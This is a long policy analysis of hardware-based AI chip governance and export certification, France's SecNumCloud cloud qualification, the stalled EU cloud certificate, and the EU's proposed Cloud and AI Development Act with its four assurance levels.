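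To save time, engineers could add a separate guarantee processor to existing servers, for example by replacing the component that connects a chip to the network. This would also work for chips already in use, but an attacker could more easily disconnect the added part. New firmware would take even less time to introduce, but it would depend on the limited security of current chips.

### Which mechanisms are ready

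Ansari's paper rates 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. The four ratings are "currently deployable", "near-term" (needing engineering but no fundamental research), "requires R&D" and "speculative". The ratings come from published work rather than from tests, and where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious assessment. These are the ones most relevant to certifying chips:

| Mechanism | What it would provide | Rating in April 2026 |
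|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centers | A count of chips and a check of records on site | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | A record of each chip from the factory onward | Near-term |
| Location by signal delay, using software | A limit on how far away the chip can be | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | The same, with better protection against the owner | Requires R&D |
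| Attestation with existing commercial features | The chip's identity and firmware | Near-term |
| Attestation that can withstand a hostile state | The same, even if the owner attacks the chip | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | The total computation in a training run | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Proof that the chips followed agreed rules | Requires R&D |
| Built-in off-switch | A chip that stops without a renewed license | Requires R&D |
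| Approval of training runs by several parties | A run that can start only if all of them sign | Speculative |

The mechanisms that are nearly ready could help a regulator find smuggled chips, but those that would show what a chip has computed are years away. Ansari considers this a mismatch because an international treaty would depend most on the second kind.

Even the top rating needs qualification. Ordinary inspections are possible today, but according to another paper Ansari cites, the most demanding audits are not. Those audits would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

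Some of the unfinished mechanisms would build on existing parts. The H100, for instance, has counters that record how many operations it performs. But Nvidia included them to help engineers find faults, and an operator can access them through the firmware, so a regulator couldn't rely on them if the operator wanted to cheat.

### New weaknesses in the hardware

Nvidia argued in 2025 that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could stop hospitals, banks or military systems that relied on the chips. Even a list of chip locations could help an enemy find another country's military data centers.

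A location check doesn't need such a switch. The chip only has to sign a reply with a key it already has, and the server that sends the challenge needs no control over the chip. The verifier could also limit the result to whether the chip was in an approved region. This leaves the ordinary risk of running additional software, which is much smaller than the risk of a remote shutdown.

The objection is stronger against hardware that can stop a chip. Publishing the design, as Petrie and Aarne propose, would let more people look for flaws, but engineers can't easily repair a flaw in silicon. Attestation has a related problem. Ansari notes that if someone breaks the encryption method built into a chip, the owner may have to replace the chip.

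### Who could switch the chips off

Countries that buy chips worry more that the United States could use the technology to disable their data centers. Under one proposal, each chip would need a digital license that a regulator renews periodically, and it would slow to 1% of its normal performance if the license expired. Another would disable chips that couldn't verify their location.

Either would give the certifier power over chips already delivered. Under the schemes BIS has used so far, losing approval affects only future deliveries. With renewable licenses, an operator could lose the use of a whole data center overnight, perhaps because of a dispute between governments unrelated to its own behavior.

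The hardware would probably be fairly small. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100. Ansari suspects the blocks would need more once engineers added protection against physical attacks. But Ansari considers the political objection more serious than the technical ones, and rates remote shutdown as "speculative" on political grounds.

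Some researchers would divide the power to disable chips among several governments, so that none could use it alone. This would reassure a country only if it, or a government it trusted, had a vote, and nobody has worked out the details. It would be simpler to have chips report their location but give them no off-switch. A government could then refuse to report, keep its data centers running and accept the consequences for its next chip order. The text the House committee passed defines the mechanism by its ability to detect diversion, which does not require an off-switch.

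### Lost sales

A tracking requirement could also hurt American chipmakers, because some customers would prefer chips without tracking. China's internet regulator has already cited American proposals for tracking as a reason to distrust Nvidia. The bill would cover exports to all foreign countries, so British and Japanese buyers would have to accept the requirement too.

For now, these buyers have few alternatives, because AMD and other American designers would have to follow the same law. The risk will grow as Huawei's supply improves, especially if its salespeople can truthfully say that a rival's chips report to a foreign government.

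Location checks could also increase sales if BIS accepted them in place of heavier restrictions. A Malaysian operator that could prove every week that its chips were still in Malaysia would have a much stronger case for a license. But under the November rule, the operator gets no benefit from providing that evidence.

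## France's SecNumCloud and the attempt at an EU-wide cloud certificate

The American schemes aim to keep foreign operators from giving the wrong people access to US chips. France's SecNumCloud addresses a European worry that a foreign government, above all the American one, could obtain data that French institutions keep in the cloud. It is also a classic certification scheme, with published requirements, authorized auditors and a certificate that expires. The EU has been trying to create a cloud certificate for all its members since 2019, but the effort has been stuck, mainly because governments disagree about whether a security certificate should depend on who owns the provider.

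### Who certifies, and how

SecNumCloud is a standard from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, which calls its certificate a "qualification". The standard first applied in 2016, and the current version, 3.2, is *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (ANSSI, 2022). It builds on ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The analyst Patience (2026), in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, counts 276 requirements.

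ANSSI makes the final decision but leaves most of the checking to authorized outside bodies. One of these, LSTI, works from a published grid that lists the minimum checks for every requirement, according to its *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*. The provider must also hire security auditors from ANSSI-approved firms. These auditors examine how the provider has set up its infrastructure and try to break into the pages where customers manage their services. If the provider sells finished software, they also read the parts of the source code that handle security. Any major change to the service requires another independent review.

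The provider pays its own auditors, as with the laboratories that test H200s bound for China. But ANSSI approves auditors in advance, which BIS doesn't do for the laboratories, so a French provider can't simply pick the most lenient auditor it can find.

The process is slow. Free Pro, the business arm of the French telecom group Iliad, announced its qualification on December 1, 2026, after more than two years of work (Boero, 2026, *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal*). The qualification covers one private cloud product, because ANSSI qualifies services rather than companies. A provider can sell unqualified services alongside qualified ones. Each qualification lasts three years.

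If a provider loses its qualification, its customers can end their contracts without penalty and take their data with them in a documented format. A provider must also tell customers within a month about any change that could weaken their protection against non-European law.

Qualification gives a provider access to public contracts. Since August 2026, a French government order has required this level of security for the state's sensitive data (Boero (2026), in *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*). Before that, the market was small. According to a government answer to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, cloud purchases through UGAP, the main public purchasing body, rose from €52 million in 2024 to €84 million in 2025. Qualified services accounted for €22 million of the 2025 total, up from €20 million the year before,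 so their share fell from about 38% to 26%. Non-European providers received slightly more, about €26 million.

### What the current version requires

| Subject | Requirement in version 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Data | The provider stores and processes customer data, and technical data such as logs, in the EU |
| Administration | Staff run and monitor the service from within the EU |
| Customer support | Staff outside the EU may help, but can reach customer data only with the customer's consent and while a vetted person supervises them live |
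| Staff | Background checks for everyone involved, and stricter ones for administrators who could act without leaving a trace |
| Headquarters | In an EU country |
| Non-EU shareholders | At most 24% each and 39% together, with no veto and no right to appoint most of the board |
| Non-EU suppliers | No technical means of obtaining customer data |

The ownership limits apply to investors from every non-EU country, including allies. An American fund could hold 24% alongside a Canadian fund with 15%, but an American and a Japanese fund could not hold 20% each. For a publicly traded company, only shareholdings large enough to require disclosure under French law count, so nobody has to trace every small investor. The rules set no nationality requirement for staff.

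The rule on suppliers also covers EU companies under foreign control. Unless such a supplier is itself qualified, it must ensure that the provider can keep the service running independently. The provider can show this by having the necessary skills in-house or being able to buy help from at least two other companies.

ANSSI acknowledges that SecNumCloud gives customers no strong technical guarantee that the provider itself can't read their data, only contractual promises. A ministry that doesn't want to rely on those promises has to encrypt its data and keep the keys.

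SecNumCloud could also conflict with the American programs. A qualified provider must promise not to disclose information about the service to third parties without the customer's written consent. A French provider would have needed every customer's permission to give BIS the customer list that the 2024 validated end user program called for, and some customers would surely have refused. The conflict is mostly theoretical for now, because France is not among the countries where AI chips generally need a US license.

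### What the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand

The rules on ownership and suppliers respond above all to the US CLOUD Act of March 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. In 2013, US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court ruled that the warrant didn't reach data abroad. Congress passed the Act while the case was before the Supreme Court.

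The Act applies to companies that offer communications, storage or computing to customers. It covers American companies, and it can also cover European companies that do enough business in the United States to fall under US jurisdiction. Even for data stored abroad, officials need a judge's warrant, based on probable cause that a crime has occurred, to get the contents of emails or files, and a court order or subpoena to get other records. The Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt what their customers have encrypted.

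A provider can ask a court to cancel a demand that conflicts with foreign law. However, the Act's own procedure is available only if the other country has an agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have one, and the EU has been negotiating for years. EU data protection law doesn't accept a foreign court order as a sufficient reason to transfer personal data unless an international agreement supports it. An American provider could therefore be unable to comply with both US and EU law.

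As far as outsiders can tell, the law has rarely affected European institutions. Amazon says it has not given the US government any business or government content stored outside the United States in response to a request since it began counting in 2020. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee the company would never pass French public data to US authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

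These statements come from companies with a strong interest in reassuring customers, and they don't settle the matter. US intelligence agencies can make secret demands under a different law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and companies may publish the number of such demands only in broad ranges. ANSSI's advice on hosting sensitive systems treats foreign disclosure laws as a threat to the cloud, alongside ordinary attacks. Protecting against a rare event is reasonable if the data are sensitive enough, but the low number of known cases is a good argument against requiring the same protection for a town's library catalog.

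Canada, like the United States, claims the power to demand data stored abroad. In 2025, an Ontario court upheld a Canadian police order for customer data that OVHcloud, a French company, held in France, Britain and Australia. French ownership alone does not protect data if a foreign court can put pressure on one of the company's subsidiaries, so ANSSI also requires technical separation.

### American software under European operators

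French ministries and companies wanted to keep using Microsoft's and Google's software, which few European providers could match. The solution was to have a European company license the software and run it in separate data centers. France has two such operators:

- S3NS: a joint venture of the French defense company Thales, the majority shareholder, and Google. It runs a version of Google's cloud that Google Cloud describes as physically and logically isolated from its worldwide network.
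- Bleu: a joint venture in which Capgemini and Orange each hold 50%. It licenses Microsoft's Azure cloud and also offers Microsoft 365. According to the European Commission, which reviewed the venture under merger rules, its customers would be French organizations that the state classes as vital or essential operators.

ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), dated December 17, qualifies S3NS's infrastructure and platform services for three years and expressly attests that they protect against non-European law. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* puts the number of services at more than twenty. AI tools were to come later, and Patience reports that S3NS's 18-month plan included the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models.

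Bleu has taken longer. Capgemini (2021) announced the project in May 2021, promising that Bleu would have its own staff in France and data centers strictly separate from Microsoft's. The company was formed in January 2024, and ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* reported that Bleu expected approval in the first half of 2026. In October 2026, Bleu opened several dozen services to general use (Clapaud, 2026, *Le cloud Bleu est là*). It is not clear whether ANSSI had qualified Bleu by then.

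If the separation works, a US warrant served on Google would yield no S3NS customer data, because Google doesn't hold the data and can't fetch it. A software update with a hidden function that sends data out is harder to guard against. Version 3.2 requires providers to inspect incoming software in an isolated zone and to be able to filter what leaves the infrastructure, which makes a crude attack difficult. But Google's cloud software is so large that no inspector can be certain of finding a well-hidden function in it, just as a Chinese laboratory couldn't be certain of finding one in an H200.

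S3NS still depends on Google for updates. If the US government forbade Google to deal with S3NS, the existing service would keep running, but S3NS would stop receiving new features and, more seriously, fixes for security flaws. Its own engineers could repair some flaws, but it is unclear how long they could keep up, and a cloud with unrepaired flaws soon becomes unsafe for sensitive data. Microsoft has promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to let European partners use it in an emergency. This would help, but a partner would still have to learn to maintain the code.

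The possibility of a cut-off became more concrete in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court.

Purely European clouds are still exposed, though less so, because they also run on American processors and use some American software. ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, has cited this dependence in partial defense of the S3NS decision. He says his agency certifies that a service is secure and out of reach of foreign courts, not that every part of it is European. That seems a fair account of the standard, but the French government's term for these services, "trusted cloud", can easily suggest that the certificate guarantees more than this.

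The SecNumCloud qualification is harder to use loosely than the word "sovereign". In July 2026, Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral advertised a "sovereign" AI service for the most sensitive organizations. Belfiore (2026) pointed out in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* that the service didn't meet the French definition.

### The European certificate that got stuck

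The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a system of European security certificates with three assurance levels: "basic", "substantial" and "high". Services certified at higher levels are meant to withstand more skilled attackers and undergo a more thorough assessment. Later that year, the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to design a certificate for cloud services, known as EUCS.

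Once a European certificate covers a subject, national schemes for the same subject lose their effect. EUCS could therefore have replaced SecNumCloud, and if EUCS had no rules on foreign law, France might have lost its own.

ENISA's first draft, published in December 2020, had no sovereignty requirements. Under French pressure, drafts from 2022 added requirements close to SecNumCloud's for the "high" level, including a European headquarters and independence from non-EU control. A 2023 draft narrowed their scope by dividing the "high" level in two and applying the strictest rules only to the upper half. In March 2024, a new draft dropped the sovereignty requirements and would have required providers only to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied to them.

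France had support from Italy and Spain, and at first from Germany, which later became more hesitant. The Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the opponents. Companies were divided too. In April 2024, 18 European firms, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, asked governments to restore the requirements. Some of them sell cloud services and would have gained from excluding American rivals, but Airbus is mainly a customer with secrets to protect. Two months later, 26 industry groups from across Europe called for a certificate that didn't discriminate against foreign providers.

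The opponents' best argument was that the proposal would limit customers' choice. American companies dominate the European market, and a bank that had to leave them might end up with a more expensive service and weaker defenses against ordinary hackers, who are a far more common problem than foreign court orders for data. Several of these governments also feared American retaliation and saw the proposal as industrial policy disguised as security. The supporters replied that it would be misleading to label a service "high" if a foreign government could force it to hand over its customers' data.

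The certificate was voluntary, but neither side could count on it staying that way. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, allows governments to require important organizations such as hospitals and energy companies to use certified services. The requirements of a strict "high" level might therefore have spread from defense ministries to much of the economy.

A compromise with two versions of "high" would have met most of these objections, as long as governments limited the stricter one to data that needed it. France itself takes a similar approach, for example with health data. These data normally need a separate certificate, which requires hosting in the European Economic Area but not immunity from foreign law, as Mondaq explains. Only certain systems must move to a SecNumCloud provider, such as the national Health Data Hub, which must do so by the end of 2026.

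The Commission had still not adopted EUCS when it proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. The revision would normally give ENISA 12 months to prepare a certificate, and would separate technical certification from questions about a supplier's country. The Commission moved cloud sovereignty into another proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which has four "Union assurance levels". EUCS could therefore return as a purely technical certificate. For now, a provider that wants to prove its independence in several EU countries has to meet each country's own rules.

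### How the Commission scores sovereignty

The Commission didn't wait for the legislation before buying cloud services for itself. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 is a method for rating bids, so a good result wins a contract rather than a certificate. It divides sovereignty into eight objectives with different weights:

| Objective | Weight | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
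| Strategic | 15% | Ownership, control and financing |
| Legal | 10% | Exposure to non-EU law |
| Data and AI | 10% | Control over data and AI models |
| Operational | 15% | Ability to run the service without foreign help |
| Supply chain | 20% | Origin of hardware and software |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards and access to the code |
| Security | 10% | Certificates, monitoring and audits |
| Environment | 5% | Energy use and resilience |

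Evaluators first give the service a level for each objective, from SEAL-0 to SEAL-4. At SEAL-0, non-EU companies have exclusive control. At SEAL-1, EU law applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, but important non-EU dependencies remain. At SEAL-3, non-EU parties have only marginal control. At SEAL-4, the EU has full control, with no critical non-EU dependencies. The buyer can set a minimum level for each objective and reject any bid that falls short.

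The remaining bids get a score out of 100:

score = sum of (points earned ÷ maximum points × weight) over the eight objectives

An unofficial rating of Bleu by the French software company Abilian shows that a single weakness may barely lower a provider's overall score. Abilian gave Bleu 125 of 167 points for its exposure to foreign law, because its structure offered protection that ANSSI had not yet certified. This question makes up about a sixth of the legal objective, which counts for 10% of the overall score, so Bleu lost about 0.4 points out of 100. On Abilian's scale, a service with no protection would lose only 1.7 points on that question, although it would probably lose more under other objectives.

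The minimum levels therefore matter more than the score. Without them, a provider could offset exposure to the CLOUD Act with open standards and efficient cooling. Abilian rated Bleu SEAL-2 on this question, so Bleu would meet a minimum of SEAL-2 but not SEAL-3.

The Commission used the framework in a tender worth up to €180 million over six years and chose four bidders in April 2026. They were STACKIT, part of the German retail group that owns Lidl; the French provider Scaleway; Luxembourg's Post Telecom, with OVHcloud and Clever Cloud; and Belgium's Proximus, whose partners included S3NS and Mistral. All four lead companies are European, but the Proximus group relies partly on Google's technology through S3NS. The Commission thus accepted the same arrangement as ANSSI, though many European cloud companies would have preferred a stricter approach.

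### What these schemes check about AI chips

These schemes certify or rate the cloud service but cover little about the chips themselves. SecNumCloud requires an inventory of every machine's model, function, location and owner. This includes much of what BIS would want to know about a foreign data center, but its purpose is to help the provider protect its network. Auditors do not have to check whether a chip performs as declared or was smuggled into the country. The standard also does not require providers to screen customers for military ties, so a qualified service could rent chips to a company that BIS wants to exclude.

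The EUCS drafts also covered services. The EU has a separate certificate for hardware and software products, EUCC, under which laboratories test how well a product resists attack. Manufacturers use this kind of certificate mainly for products such as smart cards. It could in principle cover an AI chip's security features, but not where the chip is or who uses it.

The Commission's framework comes closest, because its supply chain objective considers where key hardware and its built-in software come from. Bidders show this with documents. A cloud that trains models on Nvidia chips has a critical American dependency, so it can't plausibly reach SEAL-4 for its supply chain, even if its owners are European.

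The United States could restrict chip exports to France without affecting anything ANSSI certifies. S3NS and OVHcloud would keep their qualifications, and their data would remain out of reach of US courts, but they would have to rely on the chips they already had.

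## The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On June 3, 2026, while the EU's cloud certification scheme was still stalled, the European Commission proposed a law that would grade cloud services by their independence from foreign control. The four grades would be called Union assurance levels. Public bodies would normally have to buy services that meet at least the lowest level, or a higher level for sensitive work. The levels cover a provider's ownership, staff, data and software, but not its chips.

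### Too few data centers and too few European providers

The Commission wants to solve two problems. The first is that the EU has too few data centers, so European companies send important work to large foreign cloud companies. The second is that European customers depend on those companies for cloud services. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the market. The Commission worries that foreign governments could demand European data from these companies or order them to interrupt their services.

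*Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), treats the two problems as stages of one supply chain because cloud and AI services run on data centers.

The Commission aims to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Each country where companies are building data centers would designate at least one "acceleration zone", where permits could take no longer than 12 months. The Commission could name strategic projects and support them with EU funds. To qualify, a project would have to meet two of five criteria, one of which is using chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.

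The Commission's assurance levels are meant to reduce dependence on foreign providers, which more data centers wouldn't do if American companies owned them all.

### The four assurance levels

The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). A service qualifies for a level only if it also meets the criteria of every lower level.

| Subject | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
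|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |
| Legal seat | Provider in the EU | Provider and subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Non-EU control | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Only from countries the Commission has approved | Not allowed |
| Foreign law | No foreign duty to report software flaws early | Foreign-controlled providers must also block foreign access to data, foreign disruption and foreign sanctions | As level 2, for providers from approved countries | No foreign-controlled providers |
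| Location of equipment | EU, unless the customer asks otherwise | EU | EU | EU |
| Location of customer data | EU, unless the customer asks otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | As level 1, but no exception for sensitive data |
| Staff | No citizenship rule | In the EU, with EU citizens available on request | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Technical support from outside the EU | Allowed with safeguards | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
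| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |
| Software supply chain | No specific rule | Full list of components, code audits and a plan for replacing foreign software | As level 2 | No non-EU control over how the software develops |
| Hardware supply chain | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The certificates in the cybersecurity row would come from EUCS once the EU adopts it. Until then, providers can use national certificates or, if their country has none, show that they meet the highest security standards.

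Control means the power to exercise decisive influence over a company. SecNumCloud limits each non-EU shareholder to 24%, but the Commission sets no ceiling. Auditors would instead look at every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, and at vetoes, board seats, large loans and long-term supply contracts. An American fund with 30% and no special rights might pass, while one with 10% and a veto over strategy might fail. This test is harder to evade than a fixed percentage, but two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

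The condition on software flaws would probably exclude providers under Chinese control from all four levels. It concerns laws that require companies to report a flaw to their government before anyone is known to have exploited it, and China has had such a rule since 2021.

The citizenship rule at level 3 goes further than SecNumCloud, which has no nationality requirement. To reach level 3, a French provider with a SecNumCloud qualification would have to reassign a Canadian engineer on its operations team.

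The framework also covers the delivery of AI systems that customers use over a network, but the Commission excludes the systems themselves and their underlying models. A ministry could therefore apparently use an American AI model through a level 4 service, as long as the European provider ran the model on its own machines.

### How a provider earns and loses a level

For level 1, the provider would assess itself and publish a statement that it meets the criteria. It would send the statement and its evidence to the authority in the country of its main establishment. Small and medium-sized providers could skip this submission, because their statements would count automatically throughout the EU.

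For the other levels, the provider hires and pays an auditor. The auditor can't have sold the provider other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. Governments wouldn't have to approve auditors in advance the way ANSSI does in France, but the Commission could later add detailed rules on auditors.

The draft also excludes any firm that has audited the same provider under the law in the previous ten years. On a literal reading, a provider that submitted a new service every year would need a new auditor each time. The same firm could still do the annual reviews.

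Auditors would examine leases, server invoices, payroll records, network diagrams, access logs, shareholder registers and board minutes. They would also have the right to inspect source code. Most of this evidence shows where equipment is and who works there, which is fairly easy to establish. Showing that a foreign parent company could not reach the data is much harder.

After a positive audit, the national authority has 60 days to check the evidence and draft a decision. Authorities in the other countries then have 60 days to object. If nobody does, the recognition is valid across the EU. If the first authority rejects an objection, the objecting country can take the dispute to the Commission, whose decision is binding.

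Only the authority in the provider's home country can enforce the rules. For the largest American cloud companies, that would be Ireland or Luxembourg, where they have their main European offices. Ireland opposed ownership rules in EUCS and hosts much of the industry, so France may not trust the Irish authority to be strict. The right to object is meant to address this problem before recognition. Afterwards, another country can only ask the home authority to investigate, with an answer expected within two months.

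Recognition has no expiry date, but an auditor must review the service every year. The provider must report important changes, such as a new owner, as soon as possible. The auditor can then withdraw its opinion, and the authority can withdraw its recognition. Either withdrawal stays in a public register for five years. Authorities can also impose fines, and customers can claim compensation. These rules give a provider a much clearer idea of how it could lose its status than BIS gives the companies on its UAE list.

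### Which level a public body must buy

Each government would have to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that. The government would identify public activities that use cloud services and contribute to "the preservation of public order", in areas such as health, energy, transport, defense, policing and justice. It would then choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity, based on how sensitive the data are and how much harm would follow if a foreign government obtained them or interrupted the service.

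All other public bodies would use level 1. For example, a town library's catalog would need only level 1, while a hospital's patient records might need level 2 or 3. According to *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), an Open Future report by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, about 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1.

The Commission would write the method for these assessments, and the method would have to specify how governments use the highest level for critical activities such as defense. If the Commission considered a government's choice of level inappropriate, it could impose another. A public body that had to change services would have at most 12 months to do so.

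Public bodies could ignore the levels in exceptional cases, if no suitable recognized service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. They may need these exceptions at first, because the purchasing rules would start to apply on the same day as the deadline for governments to name their authorities, and those authorities could then take four months to recognize a service.

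Private companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory in particular cases. The Commission expects regulated companies to follow the public sector even without being required to. If they do, the levels would affect far more of the market than government contracts alone.

A separate rule would favor European technology directly. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give bidders some credit for contributing to European industry, including by using European hardware. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 and says this credit should not be decisive. But it could still decide a close contest. A bid with 90 points for price and quality and none for European content would lose to one with 80 and the full 15.

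### Three providers

Suppose three companies want to sell cloud services to a European ministry. The first is American, with a subsidiary in Dublin and data centers in Frankfurt. The second is a European company that runs licensed American cloud software, as S3NS and Bleu do. The third is European-owned and runs mostly European and open-source software on Nvidia chips.

| | American company | European company with American software | European company with Nvidia chips |
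|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Level 2 | Possible, if its parent can't reach the data or stop the service | Yes, with safeguards on the software | Yes |
| Level 3 | Only if the Commission approves the United States | Possible | Yes |
| Level 4 | No | No | Unclear, because of Nvidia's software |

The American company can reach level 1 through its Dublin subsidiary if it keeps data in the EU, including technical data about how customers use the service. Level 2 is much harder because the American parent is subject to the CLOUD Act. The company would have to show that its European business was legally, technically and operationally unable to comply with a foreign demand. Encryption alone wouldn't be enough, because the Commission's requirement also covers encrypted data. The parent would probably have to give up all administrative access and let a separate European team run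 the service.

It is unclear whether any auditor should accept such an arrangement while the parent still owns the subsidiary and can replace its directors. The Commission writes that the special versions cloud companies have launched for Europe don't solve the problem of foreign law. But it didn't exclude them from level 2, and Warso and Irion conclude that this level still leaves room for "sovereign cloud" services involving the large American providers.

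At level 3, the American company would need the Commission to recognize the United States as an "associated third country". Such a country must satisfy six conditions:

- Privacy: the EU has formally accepted its protection of personal data as adequate.
- Access to data: it can't use its power over the provider to obtain non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law.
- Continuity: it can't order the provider to interrupt services or enforce foreign sanctions that have no basis in European law.
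- Technology: it doesn't obstruct the supply of the provider's most advanced technology.
- Open market: European cloud companies can sell there.
- Public contracts: it gives European cloud services equivalent access to its own public contracts.

On a plain reading, the United States does not meet these conditions because of the CLOUD Act and its sanctions laws. Its export controls could also conflict with the technology condition. But many friendly countries also have sanctions and export control laws. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and it might have to interpret the conditions generously to admit any of them.

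The European company with American software can reach level 3 if its American partner doesn't control it. The Commission notes that joint ventures with non-EU companies can qualify. An auditor would still have to look closely at the software contract, because a long-term supply agreement combined with a shareholding can amount to control. The company must also block remote functions that could disrupt the service, have sensitive parts of the foreign code audited, and prepare and test a switch to other software. If nothing equivalent exists, the replacement only needs to provide minimal service.

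This company can't reach level 4, because Google or Microsoft controls how its software is developed. Even some open-source software might fail this test, since American companies and foundations lead many large projects. A provider could argue that anyone can copy open-source code and maintain it independently, but the Commission doesn't say whether that would be enough.

### Do the levels reach the chips?

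The third company shows the main gap in the framework, which is that the Commission expressly excludes hardware from the criteria. Auditors would check server invoices to confirm that the machines are in the EU, but they wouldn't consider who designed the chips or which government could block future deliveries.

However, the exclusion may not cover everything inside an Nvidia chip. The Commission uses definitions from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which hardware is physical equipment and software is computer code. Nvidia's chips need firmware and drivers that Nvidia writes, and most AI developers use its programming platform, CUDA. A strict auditor could refuse level 4 because a foreign company controls this code, while a more lenient one could treat firmware as part of the chip and let customers install CUDA themselves. The Commission probably didn't intend to keep every Nvidia-based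 service out of level 4, and it could resolve the question with a one-sentence clarification.

The software rules could also conflict with new American requirements. From level 2 upward, providers must block remote features in foreign software that could seriously disrupt a device. An off-switch that the US government controlled through a chip's firmware would clearly break this rule. The kind of location check Congress is considering is easier to accommodate, because the chip only has to sign a reply.

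None of this would secure the supply of chips. If BIS extended its license requirement to EU countries, a level 4 provider, like one with a SecNumCloud qualification, would keep its status and its customers' protection against foreign court orders, but it might be unable to buy new chips.

Warso and Irion want the assessment to include critical hardware and its supply chains, because dependence on foreign software is closely connected to dependence on foreign hardware. They are right that a "sovereign" label could mislead buyers if it doesn't cover the chips. But a strict hardware rule would leave public bodies with almost no AI services to buy, since no European company sells a comparable chip in large numbers. A more practical rule would make providers disclose their dependence on foreign hardware and plan for a supply interruption, for example by keeping spare chips or supporting more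 than one chip designer.

The Commission instead plans to support European AI chips and servers through research funding, strategic projects and the points awarded to bids in public tenders. These measures may help in the long run, but in the meantime, tripling data center capacity will probably increase Europe's purchases of American chips. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. But using that leverage against the United States would risk a much larger trade conflict.

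### Too strict or too weak?

The Commission says the levels are proportionate because most public services wouldn't need the higher ones and foreign companies could still compete for most contracts. One set of rules would also replace different national ones, so a provider that earned a level in Spain could use it in Poland without a second assessment.

EPRS reports that several European organizations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, fear losing access to the market and consider it discriminatory. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, is among those calling it discriminatory. An American company could not qualify for level 3 because of its nationality, however much it spent on European data centers and security.

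Connect Europe, which represents large telecom operators, and Gaia-X, an association that develops common rules for European cloud services, support the proposal but want changes. Some operators, such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, sell cloud services and would face fewer American rivals at level 3.

Warso and Irion raise the opposite objection, that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European providers grow, largely because of the public order threshold. A government would consider foreign access and disruption only for activities that passed this threshold. The rest would go to level 1, where American companies can compete much as they do now.

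Warso and Irion also warn that the levels could become a maximum. In its introduction, the Commission describes level 1 as a minimum, but the article on purchasing simply requires ordinary public bodies to use services recognized at level 1. A city that wanted to require level 3 for its school records might therefore face a legal challenge from an excluded bidder. Warso and Irion would expressly allow public bodies to ask for more.

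The rules on AI training are also narrower than they appear. From level 2 upward, foreign-operated AI systems may not learn from data generated by using a service. Warso and Irion point out that the criteria don't clearly protect all the files customers upload, or stop a provider from training its own models on customer data within the EU. Warso and Irion would require the public body's explicit permission for any such training.

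The law seems unlikely to shut American companies out. With 70% of activities at level 1 and some of the rest at level 2, these companies could keep most of their public-sector business. But the effect could be larger in countries that choose high levels, or if banks and hospitals start to adopt public buyers' requirements.

### When can public order justify excluding foreign suppliers?

The EU and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. For contracts the agreement covers, a government may not treat a locally established supplier worse because it is foreign-owned. Level 3 does this to the American company's subsidiary in Dublin, so the EU would need an exception.

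The Commission relies on the exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety". Governments can't use it for arbitrary discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade. The agreement has a separate exception for purchases indispensable to national security or defense, which would cover many level 4 contracts more easily. Civilian contracts, such as those for a tax office or a hospital, are harder to justify.

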